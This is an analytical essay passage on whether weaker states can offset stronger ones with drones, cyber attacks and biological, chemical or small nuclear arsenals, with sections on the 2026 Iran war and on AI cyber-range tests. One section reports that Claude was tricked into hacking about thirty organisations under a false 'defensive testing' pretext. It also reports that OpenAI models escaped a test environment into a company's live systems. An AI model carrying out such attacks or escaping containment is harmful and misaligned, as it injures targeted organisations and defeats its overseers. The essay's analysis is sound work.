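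Countries that had not started the war bore much of its cost. This gave them reason to press Washington for restraint, but also to buy interceptors and look for other ways to export. Feldstein fears that other weak states will now see refineries and desalination plants as fair targets, even though international law generally protects civilian facilities.

### What the war cost Iran

Iran suffered far more than the United States. American and Israeli strikes killed most of its senior leaders and crippled its navy. The strikes had killed at least 1,700 people by mid-May, and more than 30 others died during a few days of renewed American strikes in July. The Iranian Red Crescent reported damage to at least 763 schools and 316 health facilities, although journalists from The New York Times had verified damage to only 22 schools and 17 health facilities.

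Feldstein estimates the damage to Iran's economy at $270 billion, or 57% of its annual output. The American campaign had cost more than $25 billion by mid-May, less than 0.1% of annual American output. That figure excludes what higher oil prices cost American consumers, but no plausible estimate of that cost would make the two countries' losses equal.

The blockade has added to the damage. By 4 December American forces had turned back 163 ships. Central Command said in November that the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil, equal to over 6% of the country's annual output. A Wall Street Journal analysis cited by CBS News found that roughly $1 billion worth of Iranian oil had still got past the blockade. Iran's use of the strait as a weapon therefore exposed its own vulnerability, because its main export route runs through the strait.

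### Deterrence, denial and bargaining power

Iran's deterrent failed on 28 February. For years Iran had supplied weapons to groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, partly so that they would retaliate against anyone who attacked it. *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* (Juneau, 2026) points out that this did not prevent repeated American and Israeli attacks. Iran's threat to close the Strait of Hormuz didn't prevent them either, though many war games had predicted that Iran would carry it out.

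American leaders may have underestimated w, the chance that Iran would use its weapons. Iran had threatened the strait for decades but had not closed it when the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. American leaders may also have overestimated G by expecting Iran's government to collapse or surrender once its leader was dead. Too little evidence is public to say which mistake mattered more.

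The threat may deter better now that Iran has carried it out. When Israel considered new strikes in November, its prime minister held off because the United States would not support them, according to an Associated Press report that his office denies. American voters' dislike of the war and the shortage of interceptors are also good reasons for restraint. In July, American leaders ordered heavy strikes even though they knew exactly what Iran could do to shipping, so any deterrent effect is limited.

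Iran's weapons partly succeeded as a means of denial. They didn't protect its leaders, navy or nuclear sites from American aircraft. The government survived, but the United States sent no army to remove it, and bombing alone rarely overthrows a government. Iran did prevent the United States from restoring normal shipping. CSIS's Daniel Byman thinks American forces could clear mines, escort ships and send marines against Iran's coastal forces, but that Trump fears even a few deaths would be politically disastrous. If so, Iran kept the strait mostly closed because reopening it risked American deaths, even though Iran could not have won a fight for it.

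Iran made its clearest gain through punishment. In June it obtained waivers that let it sell oil freely, and the agreement envisaged a $300 billion reconstruction fund, although nobody had said who would pay for it. The United States would probably not have offered such terms in February. But Iran lost the waivers within a month, and by December it had received nothing lasting in their place. Neither Iran's attempt to compel the United States to lift the blockade and sanctions nor the American attempt to compel Iran to reopen the strait had yet succeeded.

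### Who gained?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in Foreign Affairs in June that the United States had failed to achieve its objectives in the war against a far weaker country. He warned that it would not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. The war supports his point about drones better than his point about AI. Nothing suggests that Iran had anything comparable to Maven. The United States was ahead in AI-assisted targeting but still didn't get the political result it wanted.

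Feldstein also thinks Iran played "a weak hand as capably as circumstances permitted". He is more worried about other states copying the two sides. Some may build large stocks of cheap drones because Iran's worked, and others may adopt AI targeting because the United States used it. Both could lead to greater harm to civilians.

Byman described a contest of endurance in which Iran's rulers were fighting for survival while most Americans wanted the war over and petrol prices down, and he predicted neither a decisive victory nor a clear defeat. The stalemate in December fits his account well. His forecast of a negotiated settlement looks weaker, since Trump now says he doesn't want one.

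People who emphasise Iran's losses have a good case too. Michael Froman, head of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said after the April ceasefire that it was "simply too soon to tell" whether the war had served American interests. Juneau, writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, accepts that Iran gained tremendous leverage but describes its economy as crippled and its government as deeply vulnerable at home. He expects new protests sooner or later. If they brought the government down, its performance in the strait would look much less impressive.

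Iran was almost certainly worse off in December than on 27 February, when its leaders were alive and its tankers could sail. The United States was probably worse off too, unless the damage to Iran's nuclear programme and missiles proves lasting. Juneau expects Iran to rebuild its drone and missile factories before its nuclear sites or conventional navy, which suggests that its leaders still think those weapons were worth the money. They may be right that the weapons help a government survive a war, but Iran's experience gives little reason to think they can deter one.

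### How much depended on geography

The Strait of Hormuz is only about 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and Iran has a long coast and several islands beside it. Much of the oil and gas from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar has to pass within easy range of cheap weapons. Very few states have a position like this. The Houthis can threaten the southern entrance to the Red Sea, and Turkey and Egypt control important waterways, but most weak states have nothing nearby whose loss would hurt the world economy as much.

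The American attack on Venezuela in January 2026 went very differently. American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump later boasted of winning that war in a day. Like Iran, Venezuela has a great deal of oil, but it could not stop its neighbours' exports by closing a strait. It also had no arsenal like Iran's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to geography and how much to missiles and drones.

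Without the strait or the Gulf states' refineries within reach, Iran would have killed seven Americans and destroyed some expensive radars and aircraft, while losing its leader, its navy and more than half a year's output. Few people would be asking whether it had won. This comparison partly understates how useful drones could be to other weak states, many of which have an American ally or an important factory within range. A state near a major producer of computer chips, for instance, might threaten something just as hard to replace. But it would have to attack a neighbour, which might then join the war against it.

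Even Iran's advantage could shrink if more Gulf oil bypasses the strait. Juneau recommends pipelines for this purpose, and a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guard says some Gulf oil already reaches the market through alternative pipelines. Qatar's gas would be harder to reroute because tankers load it inside the Gulf.

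## Cyber attack as a weapon of weaker states

Almost any weak state can reach a leading state's computers over the internet, while few border a strait like Hormuz. A hacking team costs far less than an air force and can work from an ordinary office. Perkovich and Levite, in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, suggest that states may be drawn to cyber attack as a way to balance the power of technically sophisticated opponents. So far, weaker states have mostly used it to steal money and harass opponents, and none is known to have prevented an invasion with it.

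### What a damaging attack requires

An attacker first needs access, meaning a way to give commands to the target's computers. This can take few resources, because a large organisation has thousands of machines and employees, and one weak password may be enough. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations deal with serious attacks, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and misuse of real accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

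Stealing files may take little more than access, but damaging machinery also requires knowledge of the target. The attacker has to know what each machine does, how the safety systems will respond and what the engineers will notice. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) points out that engineers often pass this knowledge on to each other without writing it down, so a hacker can't steal it from a computer. Getting it may take human spies, who are expensive and may be caught.

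The effect of a cyber attack also has to last. A bomb destroys part of a refinery, but a cyber attack often leaves the equipment working, and staff can reinstall the software from a backup. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its 2022 invasion, but Ukraine recovered quickly, according to *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Russian hackers then went back mainly to gathering intelligence, partly to support missile and drone attacks. To keep a power grid down for months, an attacker would have to keep finding new ways in as the grid's owner closed the old ones.

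### What North Korea and Iran have gained

North Korea has probably gained more from hacking than any other weak state, mostly through theft. In 2016 its hackers tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, according to the FBI. That was about 5% of North Korea's annual output, which is perhaps $30 billion. United Nations experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and reported that the money was helping to pay for weapons of mass destruction.

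These thefts could succeed without any lasting effect on the computers involved, and they didn't hurt any leading state enough to make it change its plans. But they may have strengthened North Korea's deterrent by helping to pay for nuclear weapons.

WannaCry, a self-spreading program that the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, did more visible harm. In May 2017 it locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment, though the attackers collected only about $140,000. The National Health Service in England cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the British government estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million.

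WannaCry was poorly suited to attacking a chosen enemy, since it also hit Russia and China, North Korea's main partners. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's software. America's National Security Agency had kept the flaw secret for its own use, until someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the outbreak, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Slayton warns that governments leave their own infrastructure open to attack when they stockpile such flaws instead of telling the companies that could fix them.

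Iran has used cyber attacks to punish its opponents. In 2012 a program called Shamoon, which American officials blamed on Iran, wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but the company kept pumping oil. Between 2011 and 2013, Iranian hackers repeatedly overloaded American banks' websites, costing the banks tens of millions of dollars, according to an American indictment. In 2022 Iran attacked the Albanian government's computers, apparently because Albania was sheltering an Iranian opposition group. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran and let the group stay.

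In March 2026, soon after the American bombing of Iran began, a hacking group called Handala claimed responsibility for a cyber attack that disrupted manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Security researchers link Handala to Iranian intelligence. The attack hurt the company and its customers, but there is no sign that it slowed the bombing. Iran did far more harm by physical means. Even if the earlier campaign cost the banks $90 million, the gas exports Qatar lost in 2026 were worth more than 200 times that per year.

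### Stuxnet and the advantages of strong states

Stuxnet, the best-known cyber attack on machinery, is widely attributed to two stronger states, the United States and Israel. The program damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant before researchers discovered it in 2010. It made the machines spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Iranian officials couldn't tell whether the cause was bad parts, bad engineering or sabotage, and they fired some of their own scientists.

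In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Jon Lindsay and Lucas Kello debated what Stuxnet meant for weaker states. Lindsay cites a report that the American government authorised $300 million for secret joint projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the staff, equipment and experience the intelligence agencies already had. The same money would buy more than 8,500 one-way attack drones at $35,000 each.

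Lindsay also notes that planning and reconnaissance took years, even though Iran's defences were poor. The plant used default passwords and had not fixed some publicly known flaws. The attackers still wore the centrifuges down gradually, which suggests they worried about getting caught. In an earlier study of Stuxnet, Lindsay concluded that cyber attack slightly increases the power of strong states over weak ones. A complicated attack requires spies, specialists and years of patience, which strong states can provide more easily.

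Lucas Kello thought this sort of scepticism missed the danger, because cyber weapons had expanded the harm that states could do to one another without going to war. North Korea's thefts are a good example of such harm, but they don't show that a weak state can use cyber attack to stop a strong one.

Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost the United States and Israel much more than it cost Iran, and set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. But she adds that both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker may still pay for such an operation. The delay may also be too narrow a measure of Stuxnet, which Lindsay later described as one part of two decades of covert campaigns, according to the Hertie School, a Berlin university where he gave a talk.

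The United States has also used cyber attack to support a raid. Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela in January 2026, according to Bahrami and colleagues. They find that cyber attack has helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger, and that the attacker still needed troops or aircraft to achieve its aim.

### Slayton's argument about skill

Many policymakers believe that cyberspace favours attack because an attacker needs only one way in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the research, finds that scholars seem to lean towards that view but have not reached a consensus. Rebecca Slayton rejects the general claim. She thinks the balance makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents, and proposes comparing

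attacker's benefit − attacker's cost

with

defender's benefit − defender's cost.

The costs of cyber attack and defence depend heavily on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. Attack looks easy because a single unrepaired flaw can let an attacker in. Suppose an attacker has found ten flaws in a company's software, and the company has an independent 90% chance of having already repaired each one. The chance that it has repaired all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the attacker has a 65% chance of finding a way in.

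Suppose that reaching the machinery takes another thirty steps, and the company has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each. The attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 10% per step, that falls to about 4%. Small improvements in routine work can defeat a long attack, even if they do little against a short one. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but real steps aren't, since a company that misses one may miss the rest for the same reason.

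Slayton blames most successful attacks on poor management by the defender. That's only partly reassuring for a leading state, because good management at its defence ministry doesn't protect a small water company.

### Why cyber threats rarely coerce

In the invented port example, suppose the smaller neighbour has secretly found a way to shut down the leading state's power stations and wants to use it to deter an invasion. If the neighbour only announces this ability, the leading state may not believe it. If it proves the claim by revealing the flaw, engineers can repair the flaw, and s, the share of the neighbour's weapons that survive, falls to zero before the war begins.

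*The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) identified a conflict between making a threat credible and keeping the means of attack secret. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the American Defense Department said in 2023 that holding its own cyber weapons in reserve does little to deter anyone. Drones don't have this problem, because a state could parade a thousand of them through its capital without revealing where it keeps the others.

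A weaker state could partly get around the problem. If it knows twenty separate flaws, it could reveal one and keep nineteen secret, though the target would then search harder for the rest. If it is known for successful attacks, it might be believed without revealing anything. It could also shut down one power station as a demonstration, but the leading state might treat that as the start of the war.

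Ransomware gangs avoid the credibility problem by locking the victim's files first and then offering to unlock them. Many companies pay, but governments find it harder to give in publicly. When a gang attacked Costa Rica's government in 2022, the government declared a national emergency and refused to pay. Because the damage has to come before the demand, this method is also a form of compellence and is of little use to a state that wants to prevent an attack.

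The historical record fits this reasoning. Valeriano, Jensen and Maness (2018) found in *Cyber Strategy* that only about one in twenty cyber operations between rival states produced any concession. The true rate could be higher, because secret threats that worked would not appear in such data. Smeets (2018) argues more optimistically in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* that cyber attack can be valuable because it gives leaders more options in many situations, which can be true even if it seldom makes an opponent back down.

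### What AI models can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In a range called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a slightly higher figure for GPT-5.5 and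 results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Cyber range | Model | Results reported in 2026 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
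| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Every completed run |

Each model had only ten attempts, so even the difference between 3 and 6 completions could be luck. The change within weeks from no model finishing to several finishing is more impressive. Cooling Tower matters because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains. Models may therefore be gaining some of the specialised knowledge that made Stuxnet so expensive. But a real plant depends on details that its engineers may never have written down, so the designers of a simulation may leave them out.

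No one defended either of these early ranges. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is harder. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route through it, but OpenAI's two Astra models found one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. About 200 such runs would cost as much as one $35,000 drone.

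A weaker state could not buy that attack as easily as the price suggests. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid capable defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets or human guidance might help a model do better.

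OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber attack, the first model to which it gave that rating. It restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A company's rating of its own product is weak evidence alone, but AISI's later test supports this rating.

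### AI in real attacks

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes two incidents outside the laboratory. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations by telling it the work was defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the hackers had to check Claude's claims because it sometimes invented results. In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

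China and OpenAI are strong in AI, but cruder tools have spread more widely. Since September 2026 the NCSC has seen several attacks by hackers using autonomous tools meant for testing security, some of which anyone can download for free. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the attackers broke into organisations and disrupted their work by exploiting simple weaknesses, sometimes unnoticed for years, and used no new flaws. They combined the tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

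### Does AI favour the weaker state?

A shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on how many attacks a weak state can run. AI could loosen that limit, even for states without the best models. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. A state could also try again after each failure. In the thirty-step example, an attacker with a 21% chance of success per try would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the defender learned nothing from the failures. Against the better-monitored company, that chance would be only about 35%.

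Bahrami and colleagues think AI could also make the effects of cyber attacks last. They compare how quickly an attacker can do new damage with how quickly the defender can recover. Suppose each attack shuts one power station for a week. With one successful attack a month, all the stations are usually running, but with one a day, seven are down at any time. Keeping that many stations down might hurt a country as much as bombing would. No state has yet kept up such a campaign. Both lead authors also work for companies that sell AI security products, so they have an interest in taking the threat seriously.

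The leading state can use the same models to find flaws in its own software before anyone else does. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it kept the model from the general public and gave selected companies and organisations early access through Project Glasswing so they could secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the project as an effort worth more than $100 million. Anthropic said the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One company's patch can protect hundreds of millions of machines once their owners install it, and many of the companies that write this software are American.

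In July 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, a Google AI agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. But such a head start for defenders may be short. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and Axios concluded that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI note that GPT-5.5's release didn't cause a cyber catastrophe, so wider access to a capable model doesn't immediately lead to disaster.

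The repair of software flaws is a serious problem for a weaker state that relies on cyber attack for deterrence. Suppose the weaker state knows of forty secret flaws in the leading state's systems, and the leading state's AI finds and repairs half of those remaining each year. After three years, only five would be left. The weaker state would have to find twenty new flaws every year to keep its stock at forty, and it might not know which of its old ones it could still exploit. AI could help it search, but the leading state would probably have better models and more chips.

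AI probably helps weak states more with theft and harassment than with deterrence. Theft needs only one careless victim, but deterring an invasion requires the opponent to believe that particular attacks will still work years later. AI makes intrusions cheaper, but attackers must still keep the software flaws they exploit secret so that defenders don't fix them. If AI eventually lets a weak state find new flaws within days after its old ones are fixed, its reputation for doing so might deter opponents without revealing any particular flaw, but there is no sign of this yet.

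### Hospitals, utilities and countries without access

Finding flaws quickly doesn't help an organisation that can't repair them. A bank can pay people to install updates overnight, but a hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer supports its software. According to ITPro, many energy systems were built before anyone meant to connect them to the internet. The NCSC now recommends dealing with flaws within hours rather than days and disconnecting old systems that nobody can properly update or monitor. A small water company may not have the staff to work that quickly, or a spare system to use if it disconnects an old one.

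The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026 and expects AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. A weaker state could cause real suffering by attacking infrastructure such as hospitals. But the leading state's armed forces would probably keep working, and an attack that killed patients might make that state's public more willing to fight.

Smaller countries also depend on foreign companies for the best defensive tools. On 12 June 2026 the American government told Anthropic that it needed licences to give foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable, the more widely used model, returned internationally on 1 July, but the American government had shown that it could cut off even its allies within days. Woodward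 and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and invest in basic security.

A state preparing to resist the United States could hardly count on such a guarantee. It might have to protect its own power stations and hospitals with weaker models while American hackers used the best ones against it.

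## Biological, chemical and small nuclear arsenals as deterrents

Since at least the 1980s, security writers have called biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb", and some call chemical weapons that too. The phrase implies that these weapons cost much less than nuclear ones but would deter a stronger state about as well.

Biological, chemical and small nuclear arsenals are cheap. A 1969 United Nations study put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, cites these figures but points out that nobody knows how the study arrived at them. He also cites an American intelligence estimate that Iraq's whole biological programme cost $100–200 million. The same money would buy roughly 3,000 to 6,000 one-way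 attack drones at $35,000 each.

Chemical and biological weapons are much more doubtful as deterrents. Brookings' *Assessments and Weapons* objects to the label "weapons of mass destruction" because it merges two very different dangers, Syria's chemical weapons and a Syrian nuclear bomb that did not exist. The phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" can cause the same confusion. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city in seconds, and masks and vaccines cannot save the people in it.

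### Why biological weapons deter badly

A weapon deters only if the opponent knows it exists and believes it would work. The state that owns it must also be able to use it without ruining itself, and enough of the arsenal must survive a first strike.

International law makes it hard for a state to tell an opponent that it has biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use but not their development or stockpiling. NTI (2025), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says many countries therefore kept such weapons as a deterrent and promised only not to use them first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession as well, so a government that announced a biological deterrent today would be admitting to a breach of international law. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, found that only the United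 States and Egypt had ever admitted to a biological programme while it was running.

Even without the treaty, a biological threat would have the same problem as a cyber threat, because revealing the weapon helps the opponent prepare vaccines, treatments and masks. Koblentz (2015), in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, contrasts this with the Cold War, when the superpowers could show off their nuclear missiles without helping the other side defend itself. But a secret weapon doesn't deter, as North Korea reportedly learned in the late 1960s. It behaved aggressively because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would hold the United States back, but the Americans didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully.

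The effects of a biological attack are also slow and hard to predict. A state that strikes first can wait for good conditions, but a state retaliating after an invasion may have to use whatever it has left, wherever it can. A government would have to experiment on people to find out how well the weapon would work.

A contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it or to its allies, and a poor country with weak hospitals might suffer more than its target. Cross and Carus think COVID-19 has probably made governments even more reluctant to release such a disease. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed non-contagious biological weapons as a deterrent instead of nuclear ones, because they could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Koblentz replied that these weapons would still have unpredictable effects, face the same defences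 and require secrecy.

A small biological programme is easy to hide, so it might survive a first strike better than an airfield would. But one defector can expose it. When Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological weapons institute, fled to Britain in 1989, British and American intelligence doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities.

The political scientist Susan Martin disagrees with Koblentz about what follows from this uncertainty. She argues that a biological attack could be so destructive that even a small chance of one should deter an attack on a state's vital interests. This is plausible under the deterrence condition. In the port example, the leading state expected to gain $70 billion. If the neighbour threatened an attack that could do $2 trillion of damage and had a 5% chance of working, the expected loss would be $100 billion. This exceeds the expected gain,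 so the leading state should be deterred.

That calculation assumes that the neighbour would certainly carry out the threat, though doing so might bring a nuclear reprisal and the end of its government. If the leading state sees only a one-in-five chance that the neighbour would accept that risk, the expected loss falls to $20 billion. Vaccines and treatments that halved the damage would cut it to $10 billion. Martin's argument works best when the weaker state faces destruction anyway and so has no reason to fear reprisal.

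Governments have mostly behaved as if Koblentz were right. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan used the weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. In April 2025 the American government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and expressed concerns about Iran and China. In 2003 Koblentz cited an official count of thirteen suspected programmes and expected the weapons to become available to more countries. Cross and Carus see no sign of such a spread. They attribute the lack of interest more to the weapons' limited usefulness than to any taboo.

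Some statistical evidence suggests that governments regard biological and chemical weapons as a poor substitute for nuclear ones. In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang examined which countries had sought each kind of weapon. Countries that wanted one kind tended to want the others too, but those that got nuclear weapons often lost interest in biological and chemical ones. Critics say the data include too many doubtful programmes. The Soviet Union is also a large exception, since it expanded its biological programme in the 1970s, when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

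Koblentz allows that biological weapons might deter an opponent from using its own. Chemical weapons seem to have had a similar effect in the Second World War, when Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas and neither used it on the other's troops or cities. But this kind of deterrence only keeps one type of weapon out of a war, and a weaker state needs to prevent an invasion.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

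Iraq is the best case for judging how well such weapons deter a superpower. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and boasted of his chemical weapons. He also claimed to have missiles that could carry biological weapons, a statement that the Washington Institute's *The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (1991) called dramatic but ambiguous. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that by January 1991 it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents, alongside a much larger chemical arsenal.

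Saddam kept some of the missiles as a secret reserve. Their commanders had permission to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. That might have been a frightening deterrent, but Israel and the United States learned of it only in 1995, four years after the war.

After the American-led coalition attacked in January 1991, Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israel and dozens more at Saudi Arabia, all with conventional warheads. People still disagree about why it did not use its chemical and biological warheads. A week before the war, Secretary of State James Baker brought Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, a letter in which President George H. W. Bush warned of terrible consequences for Iraq if it used chemical or biological weapons. Aziz later said that Iraq had understood this as a nuclear threat and had been deterred by it. Baker wrote in his memoirs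 that Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons, and that he himself had deliberately left the threat vague.

There are good reasons to doubt Aziz's account. The same letter warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, yet Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Aziz also had a motive to say that only nuclear weapons had stopped Iraq, since this was less embarrassing than admitting that Iraq's own weapons might not have worked. American leaders had hinted that they would overthrow Saddam if he used those weapons, which may have frightened him more than a nuclear strike on his soldiers. The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, so he never faced the situation he was saving the missiles for.

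Whichever explanation is right, Iraq's weapons did not prevent the attack, and fear of some kind of reprisal probably helped keep Iraq from using them. The United States didn't know about the secret reserve, so the reserve can't have been why it stopped short of Baghdad.

In 2003 American intelligence believed that Iraq had biological weapons and a programme more advanced than in 1991, but Iraq had no usable stocks. The United States vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers against smallpox, but it was not deterred from invading, and it gave Iraq's supposed weapons as a main reason for the war. In terms of the deterrence condition, the belief in an arsenal raised the American estimate of what an attack would gain. This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea of a "poor man's atomic bomb", because the stronger state believed in the weapons and attacked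 partly to get rid of them. The evidence would be stronger still if American leaders had expected mass casualties at home, but most of them apparently did not.

### Chemical weapons and Syria's answer to Israel

Chemical weapons have a longer record in war than biological ones, and attackers have mostly used them on people who could not respond. Koblentz found that in every confirmed case in the twentieth century, the country that started the fighting was the first to use lethal chemical weapons. Italy used them in Ethiopia, Japan in China and Egypt in Yemen, all against forces with little protection and no way to retaliate in kind.

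Iraq's use of gas in its 1980s war with Iran comes closer to an equalizer. Iran had about three times Iraq's population and attacked with large numbers of infantry, and Iraq used gas to help stop them. This use of gas for denial partly worked, but Iran's soldiers had too few masks and protective suits, a shortage that a leading state's army would not have.

Syria built its chemical arsenal mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, after losing several wars to Israel, whose nuclear weapons and air force it could not match. President Vladimir Putin of Russia said in 2013 that the Syrians had always regarded their chemical weapons as an alternative to Israel's nuclear ones. But Syrian officials rarely admitted to having them. The foreign ministry first did so openly in July 2012, when it said Syria would use them only against a foreign attack.

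Syria's chemical arsenal did not deter Israeli air strikes. In September 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria did not retaliate. From January 2013 Israeli aircraft repeatedly struck Syrian territory, mostly to stop weapons reaching Hezbollah. The arsenal may have discouraged a full Israeli invasion, but Israel had little reason to want one.

The Syrian government exposed itself to American attack when it used chemical weapons on its own people. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States prepared to bomb Syria. To avoid this, Syria agreed to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept or rebuilt some of its capability, and the United States struck Syria after further chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018.

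Syria's chemical arsenal did have some bargaining value in 2013, because Syria could give it up to avoid American bombing. But the United States threatened to bomb only because Syria had used the weapons.

### North Korea's small nuclear force

North Korea is the strongest example of an equalizer that works. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and its sixth in 2017, the same year it first tested missiles that could reach the continental United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads in January 2025 and enough material for up to 40 more.

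North Korea keeps its nuclear budget secret, so outside estimates rest on assumptions. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the country spent $630 million on its nuclear force in 2024, about 2% of its annual output. That money would buy 18,000 attack drones at $35,000 each. The amount stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit would cover more than two years of this spending. The campaign estimated that the United States spent about ninety times as much on its own nuclear weapons.

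A small nuclear force can deter even if most of it fails. If each of North Korea's 50 warheads had only a 5% chance of surviving an American attack, getting past the defences and exploding on a city, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The chances aren't independent, because one intelligence breakthrough might expose many launchers at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might one day provide such a breakthrough by finding mobile launchers. Even so, an American president would have to be extremely confident of stopping every warhead before risking Seoul, Tokyo or Los Angeles for anything North Korea has.

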